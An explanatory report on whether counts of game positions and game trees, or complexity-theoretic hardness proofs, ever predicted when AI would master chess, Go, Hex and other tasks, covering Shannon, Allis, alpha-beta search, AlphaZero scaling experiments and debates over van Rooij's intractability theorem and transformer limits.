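# Did combinatorial difficulty measures ever predict when AI would master a task?

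## How task difficulty is counted and what counts as mastery

Combinatorial difficulty measures describe the size of a problem by counting the positions a game can reach, the moves open to a player, or the lines of play a complete search would have to follow to the end. Computer scientists developed most of them on board games, where the rules are short and the counting can at least be attempted. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used such numbers to argue that no computer could play chess by examining every continuation. People have since used them to predict when computers would master a game, reasoning that the more positions it has, the longer mastery will take. Other writers base their arguments on mathematical proofs that a problem is hard in principle. Whether either argument ever predicted when AI would master something is a historical question, and the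 answer depends a good deal on what the numbers count and what "master" means.

### Positions and lines of play

The usual definitions of combinatorial difficulty come from *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994), a doctoral thesis on fifteen games from the Computer Olympiads, a series of tournaments for game-playing programs. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions reachable from the start of the game. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to count them all.

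Each of the nine squares in noughts and crosses holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 raw configurations. Most of these are impossible because players alternate, so the crosses must equal the noughts or outnumber them by exactly one. That leaves 6,046 boards: one empty, 9 with a single mark, 72 with two, rising to 1,680 with six marks and then falling to 126 full boards. Of these, 568 would require play to continue after somebody had three in a row, which ends the game, so 5,478 positions are legal.

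Allis also estimated the number of legal tic-tac-toe positions by sampling. He drew a thousand of the 19,683 configurations at random, checked what fraction were legal and scaled up. Ten such runs gave estimates from 4,920 to 5,983, with an average of 5,479. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to count in full, but sampling turned out to be the only method that works for chess.

Game-tree complexity counts lines of play. In tic-tac-toe the first player has nine moves, the second has eight replies, and so on down to one, which gives 9! = 362,880 move sequences. (The actual number of games is 255,168, since some end before the board is full.) The tree is about 66 times as large as the state space because different move orders can lead to the same position.

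Game-tree complexity is the number of final positions in a search that tries every legal move at every level and goes just deep enough to settle the result. This is narrower than counting all possible games. Suppose White has 30 moves and Black has 20 replies to each, including one that is checkmate. A search of two ply (one move by each player) settles the result, so the tree has 30 × 20 = 600 final positions.

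Nobody knows how deep a search must go to solve any serious game, so researchers estimate the size of the game tree by raising the branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position, to the power of the average game length in ply. For chess, Allis used 35 legal moves per position and a game length of 80 ply, which gives 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³. For Go on a 19-by-19 board, he used 250 moves and 150 ply, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰.

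### How rough the figures are

Estimates of game-tree size are very rough. Game length is in the exponent, so a small change in it changes the result enormously. If the average chess game lasts 70 ply instead of 80, the usual estimate of 10¹²³ falls to 10¹⁰⁸. For Go, Tromp (2016), in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*, a mailing-list thread among Go programmers, allowed at most 200 moves per position and 361 moves per game. That bounds the tree at 200³⁶¹, or about 10⁸³¹, which has more than twice as many digits as the usual figure. The standard chess figure of 10¹²³ covers only games of ordinary length, but the rules permit far longer ones. *The longest possible chess game* puts the maximum at about 8,850 moves by each side, and the number of possible games is at least 10²⁹²⁴¹.

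The branching factor is also an average, and individual positions can differ widely from it. Othello players have about ten moves in a typical position, but Takizawa proved that a reachable position can offer 33. In checkers the average is only 2.8, mostly because the rules force a player to capture whenever possible.

Counts of positions are more reliable, though the early ones were guesses. In 1994, Allis put chess near 10⁵⁰ and thought the older figure of 10⁴³ too low. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) points out that the older estimate left out positions after captures and promotions but included many impossible pawn structures. It also gives later upper bounds of 1.78 × 10⁴⁶ from 1996 and 8.73 × 10⁴⁵ from 2021. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, applied the tic-tac-toe shortcut to chess by drawing two million random positions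 from a set certain to contain every legal one. For each position, he and his helpers looked for either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5% proved legal, which puts the total at 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ with an error under one per cent. Allis's estimate was therefore some 200,000 times too high, and the older figure of 10⁴³ was closer.

A Go position is legal when every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) used that rule to calculate the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or about 1.2% of all possible arrangements of stones. The computation took over 250,000 processor-hours. They also counted 3.7 × 10⁷⁹ legal positions on the 13 by 13 board and 1.04 × 10³⁸ on the 9 by 9 board, which is fewer than chess has.

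Card games need a different count because players cannot see every card. A bridge player sees thirteen cards and must choose the same play for every deal that looks identical from that seat. *On the complexity of Dark Chinese Chess* (2021) therefore argues for counting information sets, which are groups of states that a player cannot tell apart, in games with hidden information. Two-player poker with fixed bet sizes has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to Müller's *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023).

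The sizes below are survey figures listed in Hsu (2024), *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, except for the exact values for tic-tac-toe. This report uses them instead of the later recounts of chess and Go because they are close to the figures forecasters had. Most of the move counts and game lengths come from Allis; the figure of 92 moves for shogi, or Japanese chess, appears in Plaat (2026), *Learning to Play*.

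| Game | Moves per position | Typical length (ply) | State-space complexity | Game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 falling to 1 | 9 | 5,478 | 362,880 |
| Nine men's morris | 10 | 50 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |
| Awari | 3.5 | 60 | 10¹² | 10³² |
| Connect Four | 4 | 36 | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Checkers (8 × 8) | 2.8 | 70 | 10²¹ | 10³¹ |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Draughts (10 × 10) | 4 | 90 | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁴ |
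| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ |
| Chinese chess | 38 | 95 | 10⁴⁸ | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Hex (11 × 11) | 96 | 50 | 10⁵⁷ | 10⁹⁸ |
| Shogi | 92 | 115 | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ |
| Go-moku (15 × 15) | 225 falling to 196 | 30 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ |
| Go (19 × 19) | 250 | 150 | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ |

The two measures often disagree about which game is bigger. Go-moku, or five in a row, has far more positions than chess but a far smaller game tree. Nine men's morris has the fewest positions of any game here except tic-tac-toe, yet its tree is much larger than Connect Four's. The claim that harder games are mastered later is therefore at least two hypotheses, and anyone who makes it has to specify which measure they mean. Given the errors above, the gap between 10⁴⁶ positions for chess and 10⁴⁸ for Chinese chess is too small to support a prediction, but a gap of fifty orders of magnitude is not.

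### Complexity classes

Theorists also measure difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. A complexity class groups problems for which these requirements grow in a similar way. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem in NP. PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of the input length but sets no limit on running time, and EXPTIME allows running time to grow exponentially.

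Measures of how difficulty grows with board size don't apply to a board of fixed size. Ordinary Othello has finitely many positions, so a huge lookup table could answer any question about it in a constant number of steps. To classify the game, theorists first have to generalize it to an n-by-n board and let play begin from any arrangement of discs. *Playing Games with Algorithms* gives the easy half of the argument for Othello. Each move fills a square and four squares start out full, so a game lasts at most n² − 4 moves. A program can go through the lines of play one at a time, using memory only for the current line, so generalized Othello is in PSPACE.

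A hardness proof for a game generalized to an n-by-n board describes how difficulty grows as n increases without limit. It concerns the worst positions on each board, which may never arise between two sensible players. It gives no difficulty figure for the standard board, where n is eight, so a forecast based on it requires additional reasoning.

### Solving a game and beating its champions

People say that computers have "mastered" a game when they mean two quite different achievements. One is solving it. Allis distinguishes three grades:

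- In an ultra-weakly solved game, somebody has established the result of perfect play from the start but not necessarily how to achieve it.
- In a weakly solved game, there is also a strategy that secures that result from the starting position.
- In a strongly solved game, there is such a strategy for every legal position.

In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and a short argument proves that the first player can always win. Draws cannot happen and an extra stone never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it. This proof meets the lowest grade of solution without showing where to play. For this reason Allis calls a game solved only when it is at least weakly solved. He also requires the strategy to run on reasonable resources, typically a few minutes of computing per move. Without that condition chess would already count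 as solved, since searching its whole game tree would give perfect play with unlimited time.

The other achievement is champion-level play, which means beating or equalling the best humans without proof that the play is perfect. Allis called this "the simpler task". A program that only has to win can consider just a few promising moves for each side. A program that has to prove a win may try just one good move for the winner, but it must answer every legal reply by the loser, however bad. Müller describes the result as "much worse scaling". Even with the best possible ordering of moves, the standard search method has to visit about the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, which for chess is still about 10⁶².

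Size measures bear directly on how hard a game is to solve. The number of positions bounds the work of listing them all, and the size of the tree bounds the work of searching forward from the start. These measures bear only indirectly on champion-level play, because a strong program needs a good evaluation function, the part that scores a position without playing it out, rather than the full list or tree. Othello programs had reached champion-level play without a solution by 1994, when Allis rated several of them clearly above the best humans but called the chances of solving the game in the near future "extremely remote".

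Champion-level play is also the less clearly defined of the two standards. In 1959 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the first to learn from experience, won one game against a human master. Many people concluded that computers had reached master level, and some believed that checkers was solved, but it took decades before programs could compete with the best players. A long match, or a rating earned over many games, is much better evidence than one upset. The most common rating scale is Elo, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them.

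### Three tests, and a rival to beat

If size or proven hardness helped predict when AI would master a task, the evidence should appear in three places, most obviously in dated forecasts. A forecast is useful here if it was published before the event, gave a year and specified the kind of mastery. Allis and colleagues set a good example in 1990, when they sorted all fifteen Olympiad games by the status they expected in 2000: solved, or played by programs above champion level, at champion level, at grandmaster level or at amateur level. Forecasts this explicit are rare, and even one that came true may have done so for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it.

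A second test ignores forecasts and checks whether computers later mastered the games with higher combinatorial difficulty than the ones they mastered first. This uses far more data, but the order in which games were mastered also depends on how much effort went into each one. Allis thought that programs for Chinese chess trailed those for chess mainly because fewer people had worked on them, and a popular game with prize money will tend to get its champion program early whatever its size.

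The cleanest test varies only the size of a task. Go has the same rules on a 9-by-9 board as on a 19-by-19 board, but the larger board has 132 orders of magnitude more legal positions, according to counts by Tromp and Farnebäck. If size matters, AI should master the small board first, and by a margin that someone could have estimated beforehand. Even so, finding an effect of size within one game would not justify using size to compare different games.

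Even a size measure that passes these tests is useful only where it predicts better than trend extrapolation, a simpler method that requires no counting of positions. A forecaster plots how well programs have done so far, extends the line, and reads off the year in which it crosses the human level. Trend extrapolation has problems too, because trends can change. In the early 1980s it looked as though each extra ply of search added about 200 Elo points to a chess program's rating, so a forecaster would have needed only to predict when faster hardware would arrive. By 1994 progress in chess had slowed, and in checkers experiments each further ply added less than the one before.

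## The view that the size of the search space sets the date

The argument from size starts with a calculation in Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that still holds. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 10³ possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes 10¹²⁰ lines of play from the starting position. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though 10¹²⁰ microseconds is actually about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would be just as impractical, because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

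Faster hardware barely shortens an exhaustive search of chess. Hsu (2025), in the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that a modern machine with 100,000 processor cores is about 10⁸ times faster than the one Shannon imagined. The search would still take about 10⁹⁸ years.

Shannon concluded only that perfect chess was impractical. Most of his paper explains how to program a computer to play skilfully, by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a pawn 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns). Size is a problem for this method too, and this version of the argument is the one that applies to champion-level play. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about 10⁹ positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each, and each further move multiplies the work by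 about a thousand. Shannon expected a machine that looked three moves ahead to play weakly, because world champions could work out some combinations 15 or 20 moves deep.

### What alpha-beta search saves

Programmers call this kind of look-ahead minimax. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, taking the highest score when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions. Black's best replies limit White's score to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

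Alpha-beta search finds the same move as a full search but scores fewer positions. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program has scored all the replies to the first move and found that the move guarantees White +1. The first reply it checks to the second move scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worse for White than the first, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to the third move scores −6, so the program skips the other two there as well. It has scored five positions instead of nine.

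The saving has a limit because the program has to prove two things. To show that White can get at least +1, it needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must check every reply by Black. To show that White can't get more, it needs only one good reply at each of Black's turns but must check every move by White. In both halves of the proof, the number of lines grows only at every second ply. With w moves per position and an even depth of d ply, each half has w^(d/2) final positions, and the two halves share one of them. The total is therefore 2w^(d/2) − 1, compared with w^d for minimax. For Shannon's example, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Plaat explains that any method certain to find the minimax value must examine at least this much of the tree.

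At best, alpha-beta reduces the number of positions a program has to score to about its square root, which lets the program search twice as deep in the same time. With 30 moves per position and a depth of six ply, it would score about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million, cutting Shannon's 16-minute search to about a twentieth of a second.

The best case depends on trying good moves first. If the program always tries the worst move first, alpha-beta saves nothing. Programs get close to the best case by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that ranked best in the previous search. According to Plaat, the first move that strong programs try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

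### From depth to dates

Even with perfect move ordering, the work of an alpha-beta search grows exponentially with depth. Each extra ply multiplies the work by roughly the square root of the branching factor, so by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. The number of extra ply that a millionfold increase in speed allows is the logarithm of a million divided by the logarithm of that multiplier. The table shows the results for the branching factors given earlier.

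| Game | Moves per position | Cost multiplier per extra ply | Extra ply from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers (8 × 8) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 26.8 |
| Draughts (10 × 10) | 4 | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| Othello | 10 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Chess | 35 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Chinese chess | 38 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Shogi | 92 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Go (19 × 19) | 250 | 15.8 | 5.0 |

If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program can search one ply deeper about every five years and a Go program about every eight. Go games also last longer, so each ply covers a smaller share of the game.

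To predict a date from search depth, a forecaster also has to assume that deeper search makes a program stronger. There was good evidence for this in chess. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored about 80% of the points, a gap of about 240 Elo. At that rate, a millionfold speed-up would add almost 1,900 points in chess. If an extra ply added as much in Go, the same speed-up would add only 1,200 points there, and mastery of Go would come later.

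But an extra ply does not always add the same amount of playing strength. Junghanns and colleagues note that the diminishing returns already seen in checkers also appeared in Othello. Heinz later found them in chess by having the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 ply. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much a ply adds in each game and at each depth, which can't be worked out from the number of positions or the branching factor.

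People did apply the argument to Go. DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, noted that many researchers had turned from chess to Go and similar games, and wrote that Go's "sheer complexity seems certain to protect it" against brute force. This was a claim about one method, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a different one. DeCoste could therefore be right about brute force and still mislead anyone who read the claim as a forecast about computers in general. DeCoste also doubted that brute force would be enough to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, citing diminishing returns at around ten ply, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

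Current textbooks still connect size with difficulty, though more loosely. Plaat writes that games with more positions are in general "harder to play" for humans and computers alike. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a report for the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, similarly says that the higher the branching factor, in general, "the more challenging the game is to any AI technique". This claim is broader than DeCoste's because it covers programs that learn as well as programs that search, but it describes only a tendency. The report lists fourteen features that make a game hard, including hidden information, chance and infrequent rewards. It adds that a lot depends on whether the program has a fast simulator of the game that it can copy and run ahead.

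### The cost of a bigger board

The best evidence for the view comes from an experiment that varied the size of a game but kept its rules the same. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The agents used the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. A neural network learns which moves look promising and who is likely to win, and it guides a search that explores only some of the possible lines of play. Since these agents don't search by brute force, the experiment tests whether size still matters once a program can learn.

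Board size did matter, and its effect was regular. Once agents began to improve, their strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for the first improvement by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from the small boards predicted performance on the larger ones, so someone who had trained agents only on small boards could have estimated how much more compute the next sizes would take.

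If a laboratory's compute doubles every year, sevenfold growth takes about 2.8 years, so each step in board size delays perfect play by that long. The first improvement is delayed by only two years per step, so the wait between early progress and perfect play also gets longer as the board grows. We would expect this pattern if size sets the date.

However, the compute needed for perfect play rose far more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell of a Hex board is empty or holds one of two colours, so the number of arrangements, counting illegal ones, rises from 3⁹ on the smallest board in the experiment to 3⁸¹ on the largest, a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴. Over the same six increases in board size, the compute rose by a factor of 7⁶, or about 118,000. A forecaster who assumed that compute grows in proportion to the number of positions would have overestimated the increase by 29 orders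 of magnitude. The useful predictor was the measured trend from one board size to the next, which nobody could have worked out from the rules of Hex.

Jones also cautioned that the pattern might be unique to Hex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained similar agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. A player has up to 288 possible moves per turn, compared with at most seven in Connect Four, although Pentago games are shorter. If a high branching factor made compute less productive, the Pentago agents should have improved more slowly.

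Playing strength improved at the same rate in both games, growing as compute to the power 0.55, or about 220 Elo per tenfold increase. The best network size for a given amount of compute also followed a single trend across the two games. Neumann and Gros calculated from Jones's data that the exponent for Hex was about 1.3, more than twice as high. They did not know why, but suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might explain it. The equal rates in the first two games count against the idea that each extra legal move increases the compute needed for further progress, though the games may still need different amounts of compute for perfect play, since one may start from further behind.

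Later work by the same pair suggests that the shape of the game tree matters as well as its size. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and Oware, a relative of awari, playing strength rose with network size only up to a point, then fell. Both games are small by the usual counts, but players keep removing pieces, so the tree first widens and then narrows to a limited set of near-empty boards that recur often. In Oware, the largest networks were better at judging these simple endings but worse at judging openings, which matter much more. Chess and Go trees don't narrow in this way, so these games may not have the same problem even though they are much larger.

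The same experiments compared what is hard for a search program with what is hard for a network. In Connect Four, a conventional alpha-beta solver needs the most time for the positions that occur most often, because these tend to come early, with the most play still ahead. The networks tended to be most accurate on these same positions. Neumann and Gros's explanation is that the networks learn common positions first, however long those take to search. Accuracy on single positions is only a rough guide to playing strength, but the result shows that positions that take long to search are not necessarily hard to learn.

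Programmers can also reduce the compute needed to learn a large board by reusing what a network learned on a smaller one. Scaling experiments like Jones's treat each board as a separate task, but *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) describes a network by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv that accepts Othello boards of any size from 5 to 16, so it can train on a small board before a larger one. If enough skill carries over, each increase in board size will take less compute than separate training runs suggest.

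### What would count against the view

People who hold this view have to choose their measure before looking at the results, because different measures can give opposite predictions. Plaat estimates that the dice give backgammon about 250 moves per position, as many as Go, but that it has only 10²⁰ positions, fewer than the usual figure for checkers. Computers should therefore master backgammon late if the branching factor sets the date, but early if the number of positions does. For no-limit Texas hold'em poker, published estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁶¹ states. Goodman and colleagues list 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ states for Atari video games, based on counting possible screen images, and 10¹⁶⁸⁵ for the strategy game StarCraft II, which implies that the simple arcade games of the 1980s should be harder than StarCraft II.

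Once the measure is fixed, the view predicts that computers will master games with smaller trees first. If they reach champion level in a game with a far larger tree well before they do in a game that has a smaller tree and has had as much attention, the view is wrong about that pair.

The view also implies that, if strength comes from searching deeper, a champion program for a larger game should have to examine more positions than one for a smaller game. Shannon already recognized that selecting moves could avoid this. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master choosing a move considered only 44 positions, and Shannon argued that with the possibilities growing a thousandfold per move, "a little selection goes a long way". A program that reliably picks out the few moves worth considering searches a much smaller tree than the rules allow. Predicting dates from size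 therefore requires assuming that this kind of selection improves slowly, or at a similar pace in every game.

These assumptions matter less for solving a game, which researchers tried to forecast in tables from 1990 and 2000. For champion-level play, the view depends on all of them, and also on progress following the growth of computing power. If programs for a large game improve by hundreds of Elo points in a year or two on similar hardware, then better methods brought the date forward, and no one could have predicted from the number of positions when someone would find those methods.

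## The view that complexity proofs limit what AI can master

The argument from size does not cover better methods, because the number of positions in a game limits only programs that examine them one by one. A proof that a problem is intractable would cover them, because it applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. It shows that none of them can solve the problem in polynomial time, the limit that defines the class P.

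Some writers have concluded that complexity proofs protect human work from AI. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

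The difficulty with this conclusion is that if human thinking is a form of computation, a proof that no algorithm can do a task also proves that no person can. The physicist Roger Penrose therefore denied that thinking is computation of the ordinary kind. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see such truths anyway. *Paradigms for computation* cites computers' growing skill at mathematics as evidence against this argument, and AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures.

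More recent arguments assume that thinking is computation. Some concern how a machine could learn a human ability, and others concern the limits of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

The main argument about learning comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a human might do in it. The situations are strings of n bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ is appropriate in situation s. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

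Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A behaves appropriately in a randomly drawn situation, and the fraction on the right is the probability that a blind guess is appropriate. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. With two possible behaviours, one of them appropriate, and a margin of 1/n², an algorithm facing 100-bit situations needs to be right only 50.01% of the time. The learning method's own probability of success can be similarly small.

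Van Rooij and colleagues make the other conditions generous too. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, the engineer can use any present or future learning method, and at least one program that meets the standard exists. They also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. The difficulty then lies in finding the program, so the result would hold even if human thinking is tractable. They reason that a problem intractable under these conditions must be at least as hard in real life.

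Their proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label every time.
- No program of at most k bits predicts the label more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

The solver has to decide which of the two statements is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the statements are so different that the task sounds easy.

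Suppose somebody had a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem. They could run it on the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh strings. After enough repetitions, the best program found will almost certainly beat chance if a perfect short program exists, and can't beat chance if no short program does. They could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by checking the best score. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

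Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that any AI built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They extend the conclusion to general abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and call systems that appear to have them "decoys". They treat chess differently because its board and rules define the problem in advance.

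### Human data and arbitrary data

The argument is flawed because D changes meaning between the thought experiment and the proof. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D begins as the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, including the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human data might fail on those strings, in which case it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every distribution, which theorists have essentially known since 1984.

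Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can learn. The proof does not depend on the data being human, so it would also apply to a program learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously easy to learn. It would also rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks were already doing this in 2012.

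This objection also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low passing mark make the engineer's job easier, but having to handle the worst possible distribution may make it much harder.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could try to avoid needing one by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose results a learner couldn't predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that the task is much easier for a learner that sees the written steps. The learner may also have seen computer code for the same algorithm.

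A new proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method about which patterns are likely. Convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. No method can learn everything, but one with the right bias can quickly learn a particular kind of structured data. Guerzhoy treats inductive bias as an obstacle to repairing the proof, separate from the mistake in the existing one, and does not claim that human-level AI is learnable.

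The exchange has not changed van Rooij's view. In the preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest cite the theorem and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (human-level general AI). They do not discuss the objection about the distribution. When the journal version appeared in 2026, van Rooij repeated in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that even astronomical resources would not get AI systems close to human cognition.

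Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable for any physical process, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened on Earth or P equals NP, which most theorists believe is false. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level minds are intractable to produce, but it doesn't show how soon engineers will produce one, since evolution took billions of years.

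### The computation behind each token

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that processing N tokens takes roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. They found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it is a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

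Sikka and Sikka argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". Their proof relies on the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

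The time-hierarchy theorem does not establish which everyday tasks are among those problems, and Sikka and Sikka's own examples don't fit well. One is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 2n² tokens, and the formula then allows at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than enough. Another is counting the strings of length k that a set of n tokens can form. The answer is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

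Their example of checking another agent's work has a similar problem. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare it with all 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible routes. A method from 1962 avoids this by storing the best way through each subset of the cities, which takes about 420 million steps (20² × 2²⁰). Llama performs 260 times as many operations to process a 17-token prompt. These operation counts don't rule out that a transformer can do the tasks, though they don't prove that it can.

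William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more precise limits by comparing transformers with circuits. A standard transformer with limited numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with majority-vote gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is probably outside this class, although that depends on an unproven assumption.

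But this limit applies to a single pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for each token. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models get around the limit, because each step still uses a fixed amount of computation and the models write far too few tokens for many complex tasks. But the total computation grows with the number of tokens. Llama's figure works out at about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add at least 64 trillion. The shortage of tokens is a real constraint on tasks whose steps multiply exponentially, but people and conventional software can't handle those tasks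 either. A model that can write and run a program can also use it for long calculations that would be wasteful to do in tokens. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention composite systems as a possible remedy. Their limit therefore applies at most to a single model working without tools, which is not how people use AI agents.

Other theorems show that every language model must make mistakes on some inputs. Their proofs construct, for any given model, inputs that the model gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions against drawing practical conclusions from such constructions, since unavoidable mistakes may still be very rare.

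### Approximate answers and small advantages

Even a correct hardness proof may matter little in practice. Gwern reconstructs the argument that it would matter, and thinks nearly every step is questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small examples of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger examples than its rivals and gain only slightly greater rewards, so the long-term effects of AI would be small.

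The claim about small examples doesn't account for the difference between the worst case and the cases people care about. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities and is NP-hard, programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

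People can also change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for weaker vision. In a related argument, Rapaport (2023) says that general AI may not require a perfect model of the human brain and mind. Rapaport is responding to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, which argues that general AI is impossible because nobody can create such a model.

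Chess is a counterexample to the assumption that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. A millionfold speed-up lets a program search about eight ply deeper, which could add more than a thousand Elo points. Gwern compares two players separated by a smaller gap, Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, and the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016. Komodo would be expected to score 94% in a single game and to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. These percentages are rough, since they ignore draws and human and computer ratings come from different pools of opponents, but they show how an edge in each game becomes near-certain victory in a match.

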